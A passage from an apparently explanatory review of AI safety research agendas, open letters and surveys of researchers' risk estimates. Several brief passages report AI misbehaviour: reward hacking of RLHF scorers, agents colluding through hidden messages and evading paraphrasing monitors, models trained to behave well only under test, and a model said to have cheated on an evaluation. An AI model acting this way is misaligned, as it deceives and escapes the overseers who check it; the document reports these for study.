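Their best idea on alignment is to link it with robustness. If the network that scores a model's answers in RLHF makes mistakes, the model will tend to find and exploit them, much as an attacker would. Methods for resisting attackers could therefore also reduce reward hacking.

Systemic safety matters because even a well-aligned model is dangerous if a thief can copy it or take over the computer it runs on. Hendrycks and colleagues propose machine-learning tools that repair insecure code and detect intrusions and, more speculatively, tools that help governments forecast the effects of their decisions.

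"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" makes a better argument for starting early than the insurance comparison of 2015, because it addresses how long safety work takes. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in development. The Internet's designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully repaired it. People also need time to find the faults in safety methods. A peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem stood for years before anyone found the error.

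The 75% figure comes from conventional engineering and may be too high for AI, since developers train new models often and can change their approach each time. But a company racing its competitors may not want to. Hendrycks and colleagues blame competition for Boeing's unsafe design of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### Eighteen challenges for language models

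By 2024 language models were the most prominent kind of AI, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) set out a research agenda devoted entirely to them. It describes 18 challenges: seven in the scientific understanding of the models, six in the methods for developing and deploying them, and five in their relations with society. It also lists more than 200 research questions, each roughly big enough for a graduate thesis. The list gave newcomers many questions to work on, though its length also reflects how little researchers had settled.

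One new difficulty is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in a user's request without any change to its parameters. Users can therefore teach a model things after the developer has finished testing it. One research group has proved that a relatively small model can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If real models were like that, no safety training could stop a sufficiently clever user from getting forbidden behaviour. But the proof depends on parameters the researchers set by hand and on unrealistically long prompts, so nobody knows whether it applies to the models companies train.

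Anwar and colleagues also return to Critch and Krueger's problem of multiple AI systems, this time for LLM agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. Agents that are safe separately may not be safe together. One reason is that companies build many products on the same few models, so the products fail in the same way. Suppose three programs check every payment and each misses 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fraud only one time in a thousand, but if they run on the same model and miss the same frauds, one fraud in ten gets through. Researchers have found that a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models too. Anwar and colleagues ask whether giving each agent a different "personality" or set of ethical principles would make the agents different enough to avoid shared failures.

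Agents may also collude by hiding messages in innocent-looking text. In one study that Anwar and colleagues describe, agents did this even when researchers had told them not to. Training can favour secret communication if it helps agents score well on a joint task, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. A monitor could paraphrase every message to destroy hidden signals, but a code based on meaning rather than exact wording might survive. Earlier research on groups of learning systems offers some remedies, such as contracts and reputations, but it is unclear how well they will transfer to language models, which lack the explicit objectives those systems had.

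The agenda examines trade-offs between safety and performance, which matter for competition. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests can make it less helpful, and a company that accepts this loss may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anwar and colleagues compare several ways to make the trade. A developer can restrict what a model knows, producing a "savant" that excels in some fields but is ignorant about weapons. The developer can also restrict the tools the model may use, or specify how it should do a task instead of only stating the goal. Specifying the method prevents some unpleasant surprises but also rules out some inventive solutions.

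The evidence is mixed on how much performance a model must lose to be made safe. Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles, improved on ordinary RLHF in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Other researchers argue that large losses of performance are unavoidable. Better measurement would help settle this, because safety is usually measured by whether people judge an answer harmful. That may be enough for a chatbot, but an agent can also do harm through its actions, such as deleting the wrong files, even when its answers are polite.

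Tests of language models also have more general problems. A small change in wording can alter the result, test questions can leak into the training data, and developers can train a model to behave well only in the situations testers are known to try. Many tests also cannot distinguish a model that is unable to do a task from one that could do it but doesn't. METR faced a version of this problem when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

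### Ten priorities for society

*Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists ten priorities, of which only the first two are mainly about understanding AI systems and making them safe, reliable and fair. The other eight concern regulation, disinformation, universities' access to computing power, the loss of academics to industry, jobs, diplomacy, slow psychological and cultural effects, and catastrophes. The four authors had founded or led the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the successor to the 2009 AAAI panel.

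Some of these priorities affect whether the research can happen at all, since academics who cannot afford to work with the largest models cannot study new faults when they first arise. Others concern harms that would remain even if every system did exactly what its designer intended, such as dependence on AI companions. The recommendations, as their authors acknowledge, are much less specific than Anwar and colleagues' research questions, so they show what beneficial AI requires more than they show that anyone knows how to achieve it.

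They also suggest a change of mind about danger. Horvitz's 2009 panel was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. Fifteen years later, he and his co-authors listed "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems" among the catastrophes to investigate. They also wanted laws against deploying powerful systems that do not meet standards of due diligence.

### The call for a pause

The open letters changed more abruptly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and later that month the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 at once, and to keep up the pause for six months or longer. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every important developer, and to be imposed by governments if the companies did not agree quickly.

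The signatories wanted a pause mainly because of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They also feared propaganda and the automation of "all the jobs". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. Research was thus one of many requests in 2023, whereas in 2015 it had been almost the only one.

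Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, and the Institute's page now shows 31,810. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the early signatures included forgeries in the names of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Institute then began verifying new signatories. Genuine signatories included Musk, Wozniak, Russell and Bengio. In a statement quoted in Communications of the ACM, Bengio said AI had passed a critical threshold because machines "can now converse with us and pretend to be human beings". The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign.

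Hendrycks and colleagues thought safety ideas take years to prove, so the proposed six months make more sense as time to agree on rules than as time to finish the research. It was also unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, as former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In 2025 the Institute went further and published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

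### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. CIO Dive also lists Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names.

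DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the Center explained that people found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to "open up discussion". Hendrycks told ABC (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*) that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

The sentence mainly supports one of the three parts of the 2015 claim, importance. The word "priority" implies some urgency, but the signatories did not give a date, a probability or a research direction. Signing also committed them to little. Altman had not signed the call for a pause, which would have stopped his company's main work, but he could sign this sentence without changing anything at OpenAI. Still, the signatures showed in May 2023 that several of the field's most eminent researchers worried about extinction, not only outsiders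 such as Musk and Hawking.

### A third of the budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the most specific request for research in these years. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of safety problems and on ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

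The paper cites estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. If spending followed the same proportions, which is only a rough guess, safety's share would have to grow 11 to 33 times to reach the proposed third. The paper gives no calculation for this fraction, which expresses a judgement that safety deserves funding comparable to that for making AI more capable. A share has the advantage over a fixed sum that it keeps pace with the budget. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, and if a budget grew at that rate, a fixed sum that started as a third of it would be a ninth a year later.

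Bengio and colleagues argue that people should take seriously the possibility of AI that outperforms humans in many critical fields "within the current decade or the next". Russell, one of the authors, had earlier guessed that human-level AI would take about eighty years. That best guess is compatible with taking the possibility of a much earlier date seriously, but the shorter period makes it much more important to start preparing early. The paper also returns to the logic of home insurance, arguing that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon.

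Some of the research they list is meant to make AI reliably safe, through better oversight, robustness, methods for understanding a model's inner workings, and ways to include the values of different populations. The rest is meant to support regulation or limit the damage when safety measures fail. It includes tests for dangerous abilities. These tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so any decision that relies on a model being below some threshold needs a wide safety margin.

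Unlike the 2015 letter-writers, Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve these problems in time. They therefore also want governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if necessary. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, as aircraft makers do. The strictest rules would take effect automatically if AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could therefore support the same law.

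Some of the documents from 2023 and 2024 share authors, so they are not fully independent opinions. Bengio and Krueger, for example, contributed to both Anwar and colleagues' agenda and the Science paper, and Sheila McIlraith co-wrote the Science paper and the ten priorities.

### The objection from present harms

The Future of Life Institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models, in support of the pause. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter within days. In a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.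 They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but called these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave examples in Scientific American: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. A pause would not have helped a man whom the police arrested because a face-recognition program misidentified him. The police were already using the program, which is far less powerful than GPT-4. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* added that the letter misdescribed even the dangers that worried both its signatories and their critics, such as those to jobs and from misinformation.

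Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Musk's foundation, which gave about €3.5 million. When the extinction statement followed, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* argued that the industry should not set the values for future AI, and that governments should pass laws to protect people's rights now.

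This suspicion fits the extinction statement better than the call for a pause. The heads of the leading companies declined to sign the pause proposal, which would have restrained them, and several then signed the extinction statement, which did not. Their signatures alone do not show whether they were sincere. Even if some had a commercial motive, the risk could still be real, and that motive would not explain why academics with no product to sell agreed with them.

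### Does one worry crowd out the other?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. More investment also does not necessarily take attention away from present harms. The paper does acknowledge that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could cause such a distraction.

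*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports experimental evidence from Hoes and Gilardi that people exposed to accounts of existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't show what happens when a parliament has time for only one AI bill or a foundation has a fixed budget. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from documented harms.

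Experts do not divide neatly into two camps, one worried about familiar harms and the other about possible catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8% of participants), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%. No area came close to a majority, and familiar harms ranked beside possible catastrophes.

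Some researchers argue that present and future harms from AI are connected. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the political and social damage from today's AI could make other threats to humanity worse. For example, widespread false information might weaken a country's response to a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues say that addressing present or future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and remedies. In 2023 a working group on AI policy at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, agreed that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention", in a passage that VentureBeat quoted.

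The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Funding work to detect bias in a hiring program will not necessarily help anyone control a future agent, and a law on labour practices does not limit training. Bengio and colleagues ask for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but they do not say how to divide the money between the two.

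## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2016 to 2026

These papers and letters give the views of people who volunteered them. Surveys can also reach less outspoken researchers. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which received one of the small 2015 grants, has run four surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, asking nearly the same questions each time.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers those of 2022 and 2023. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. The figures given here for that survey come from coverage by the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

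| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more | Median chance of extinction or similar | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 49% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 68% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 72% | 10% | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Extinction or similar" includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2016 survey had no direct question about these outcomes, so its 5% comes from a broader question about whether the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the fourth survey, AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed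 the remaining 1,580.

### What "more" means

The survey question was "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", to be answered "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Safety research meant any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than making systems more capable. Examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, policy research and work on long-term existential risks, so the definition covers most of the 2015 agenda. Half of the respondents in 2023 also saw an example about bias, which did not affect the results.

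In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 34% of 1,329 respondents wanted much more priority for safety research, 36% wanted more, 22% about the same, 6% less and 2% much less.

These answers are relative to what society was doing in the year of the survey. A researcher who wanted more in 2016 and still thought the field too small after it grew severalfold would have given the same answer in 2024. So would someone who wanted to add only 5% to the budget. Respondents didn't have to say what should receive less money in exchange. The 72% is therefore not evidence that researchers support spending a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, as Bengio and colleagues proposed.

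The increase between 2016 and 2022 is probably real. The share rose by 19 percentage points, and the margins of error were about eight points in 2016, when 167 people answered this question, and six in 2022, when 263 did. The later increases, from 68% to 70% and then 72%, are small enough to be due to chance.

Another set of questions comes closer to testing the 2015 claim. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But as a group they did not see it as especially urgent, since 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems and 30% thought it less valuable.

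This is more consistent with the 70% than it looks. Someone who thinks alignment is only as valuable as the average AI problem could still think it neglected, since so few AI publications concern safety. Safety research also includes a lot besides alignment. Still, the people who wrote the 2015 letter would have hoped for more than 31%. The surveys also don't cover which research directions are promising, a question on which *Expert Survey* (2025) polled specialists.

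### The researchers who did not reply

About nine in ten of the people invited to the fourth survey did not answer it. If r is the response rate and s the share of respondents who want more safety research, then the share among everyone invited lies between

r × s and r × s + (1 − r)

With a response rate of 10.3% and 72% of respondents wanting more safety research, the share of all researchers surveyed who want it could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The lower figure assumes that every non-respondent disagrees, and the higher one that they all agree. For the 2023 survey, the range is 11% to 95%. Because so many researchers did not respond, the surveys do not prove that most AI researchers want more safety research.

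The majority in the fourth survey would disappear only if fewer than about 47% of non-respondents wanted more safety research, compared with 72% of respondents, a gap of about 25 percentage points. In the survey about COVID-19 by Vickers and colleagues, agreement was about six points lower among late respondents than among early ones. A gap four times as large is possible, particularly if people who find the subject tiresome also ignore emails about it, but the data should show some sign of it.

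AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, looks for such signs, mostly in the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, so people who weren't interested in risk had a reason to take part. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Extinction first came up on the third page, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about catastrophe.

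The most persuasive check concerns respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of alarm, and their median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

AI Impacts also compared how often different groups replied. Women replied at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, expected HLMI sooner, and gave higher estimates of the danger. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the results more alarming. Authors with more than 1,000 citations also replied less often, but 59% of them gave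 "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

These checks make a very large bias unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the fourth survey, because its response rate was lower and a survey that has made headlines is easier to recognise. They also mostly concern the extinction estimates, although a bias towards worried people would presumably affect both questions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not responded. Twelve did, and two of them said they feared consequences of such research, such as attention moving from "systemic problems" to long-term risks. Open Philanthropy, which also funds safety research, helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace replies that much of the money raised specifically for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce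 bias, and the anonymised data are public.

AI Impacts probably also under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced models, because it collects names from papers at six venues where these researchers publish less and less. These researchers see new models first. Portfolio notes that the heads of the leading laboratories expect much faster progress than the median expert on another panel does. If their employees agree with them, a fuller sample would have given earlier dates. Its effect on the estimates of danger is harder to guess, since these employees know more about the systems but also have a financial interest in them.

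Convenience samples can't reliably show how many AI researchers hold a view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same extinction question to an audience at Harvard and got a median of about 50%, ten times the figure from AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event on AI risk, so it did not represent any wider group. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, of whom 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews are useful for learning how people reason, but not for estimating how many agree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which would have a margin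 of error of almost ten points even if the 103 were a random sample. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers of a 2026 series of interviews with current and former laboratory employees admit that they found people through their own contacts.

### How dangerous researchers think AI is

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Most of that increase comes from respondents' preference for round numbers, since few answer 7% or 8%. Across the three wordings of the question in 2023, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. In 2024, 51% did, and because that share had passed half, the median rose to 10%. The mean for the general wording rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

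Answers varied widely among respondents. In 2024, a quarter put the chance at 25% or higher. In 2023, 42% gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance. Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more.

It is also unclear what the respondents had in mind. "Severe disempowerment" could mean a world in which people survive but machines make all the decisions, and AI Impacts concedes that extinction may account for only a small part of the total. A newspaper that reports the 10% as the chance that everyone dies goes beyond what the survey found.

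Other surveys have produced different numbers. Grace and colleagues list several:

- A 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences found a median of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes.
- In 2022, 36% of researchers in language processing thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of those invited took part.
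- Also in 2022, a forecasting project by Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. AI specialists gave a median of 3%. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues also found that wording can greatly change the answers. When they gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. Grace thinks AI researchers are less susceptible because they are used to numbers, and she points out that those who have thought most about the subject give somewhat higher figures. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers, so their estimates of 5% or 10% may be less reliable than they look.

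O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025 with an open question about their main concern. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. The response rate was 4%, even lower than AI Impacts'. Both surveys' results can be true, because researchers can take existential risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

Relying on these surveys assumes that people who build AI are the right people to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Their estimates deserve some weight because these experts know what the systems can do, but many of the estimates are first impressions.

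### A panel that could change its mind

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. To improve on first impressions, participants in a Delphi study give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The later rounds should reveal when two experts differ only because one has misunderstood a definition, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone eminent.

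The experts rated 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. For each, they divided a 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carried on as before and one with "pragmatic mitigations". In the first scenario, the average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, at 21.5%, and was 16.6% for competition between developers.

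With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The other 13 that had been above 10% fell below it, which suggests that the panel thought fairly ordinary measures would help. But a fall from 11% to 9% would be enough to count, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the AI Impacts surveys. It includes any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, as Hurricane Katrina did, as well as intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation. The two numerical thresholds are also far apart. They would be equivalent only if a life were worth $100,000, but American regulators typically use a figure above $10 million. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack by 2030 and one who expects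 a million deaths would both report a catastrophe. The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not match.

The 18 figures can't simply be combined either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Some panellists may believe that, but it's more likely that the risks overlap, so one disaster is counted several times. For example, the study notes that an AI system that helped terrorists make a virus would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

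The panel also has the selection bias common to invited groups. Its members had agreed to spend three rounds thinking about AI risk, and many became co-authors of the paper, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was already arguing for early preparation in 2015. The study is good evidence of how informed people rank the risks, but much weaker evidence that the probability of any of them is really 10%.

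### Why the dates differ by decades

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The results are the years by which the pooled forecast reaches 50%:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
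| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Researchers gave a later date for automating all occupations than for all tasks, which makes very little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. People asked about tasks are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of the hardest case, they may well give a later date for all jobs.

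The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached. The rest gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. In 2023, the first form produced a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second produced a 50% chance within 34 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two steps for turning hundreds of answers into one date. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2035 and is almost certain of it by 2045, while another gives it a 50% chance by 2150 and no chance before 2100. The average of their 50% years is 2092. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, and the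 average for 2045 is already almost 50%. The two methods therefore give dates almost half a century apart for the same two opinions.

The year 2042 means little by itself, but the shift from 2060 to 2047 to 2042 is more informative because the questions hardly changed. One puzzle is that between 2016 and 2023, the expected date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the expected dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in both surveys, such as writing a hit song or folding laundry, moved later.

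*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) provides an outside check on the earlier dates. The 296 newly contacted researchers in its 2019 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost exactly what AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, executives, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. The panel's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%), and the date by which it gives AGI an even chance must be later than 2050.

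The panel gave a date later than 2042, which is surprising next to the AI Impacts result. The institute defines AGI as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This is demanding, but it leaves out plumbing and surgery, which HLMI includes. The panel also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, when AI had progressed further. For both reasons, one would expect an earlier date.

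Because AGI is hard to define, the institute sometimes asks panellists to predict what the panel will say in future rather than what will happen. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* describes a mistake this caused. The average expert had predicted that in 2030, 23% of panellists would say that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after a reader objected. The two can differ widely, since someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

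Panellists also disagree with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites their estimates of the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

The chance of an early arrival matters more than the median date in deciding whether to start research early. The 2023 survey's pooled forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the question about occupations, the 10% date was 2037. If research that takes 20 years began only when the date became clear, it would finish too late in a good part of both forecasts.

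### Agreement on research without agreement on danger

Support for more safety research has been steadier than forecasts of AI progress or estimates of danger. It was 68%, 70% and 72% in the last three surveys, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 18 years and estimates of the probability of extinction still ranged from almost zero to more than a quarter.

Support for more safety research also extends to people who are not very worried about AI. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research at least "to a large extent". Since 70% wanted more safety research, at least a quarter of all respondents must have held both views. AI Impacts gave the two questions to overlapping random subsets of respondents, so the shares are comparable. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% of respondents thought Good's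 argument that AI would lead to something like an intelligence explosion was likely to be right.

Researchers probably want safety research for many different purposes. A researcher can support work on robust and beneficial AI because of deepfakes, for example, without thinking about superintelligence. In 2024, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 70% said the same of authoritarian control, inequality and dangerous groups getting powerful tools. The figures were 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

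Researchers do not agree, however, on whether AI progress should slow down. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose slower, 34% chose faster, and 29% chose the current speed. The share who wanted "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. The 2015 letter's request for more research is much closer to what most surveyed researchers want than the 2023 call for a pause.

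Some of this steadiness comes from the question itself, because "more than now" is a very mild request and respondents give up nothing by agreeing to it. AI Impacts tried several wordings of its questions about dates and extinction, and the answers differed, sometimes hugely. It has varied the question about research only by adding the example about bias. Support might be much lower if a survey asked AI researchers to give up a tenth of their own funding for safety work.

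## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

In the surveys, researchers reported how much safety research they wanted, but not which kinds. Participants in two international meetings in Singapore considered which kinds to prioritize. The first meeting, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 people from 11 countries and led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The second, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026) then revised the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and added a companion report on AI agents.

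### How the two reports came about

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, with earlier lists of priorities, including Anwar and colleagues' agenda for language models and lists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its official notice is dated 8 May 2025, only 12 days after the meeting, so much of the text probably existed before the participants arrived. The 2025 report therefore partly summarizes opinions that researchers had already published, with corrections from the participants.

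In 2026 Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, led the writing. They sent drafts to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone at the meeting, and revised the text over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The committee included Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, and three prominent Chinese academics, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. It also included Russell and Tegmark, who had written the 2015 agenda with Daniel Dewey.

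The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. They all took part as individuals, so their companies have not promised to do any of the research. Casper and Mindermann describe comments but no votes, and the list of contributors names people who took part in the meeting. Being listed is therefore weaker evidence that someone agreed with any particular sentence than the 90% threshold at Asilomar in 2017 was.

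### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the number of governments backing it as 33, while Casper and Mindermann give 29. The Singapore reports are companions to the International AI Safety Report and cover what researchers still need to find out.

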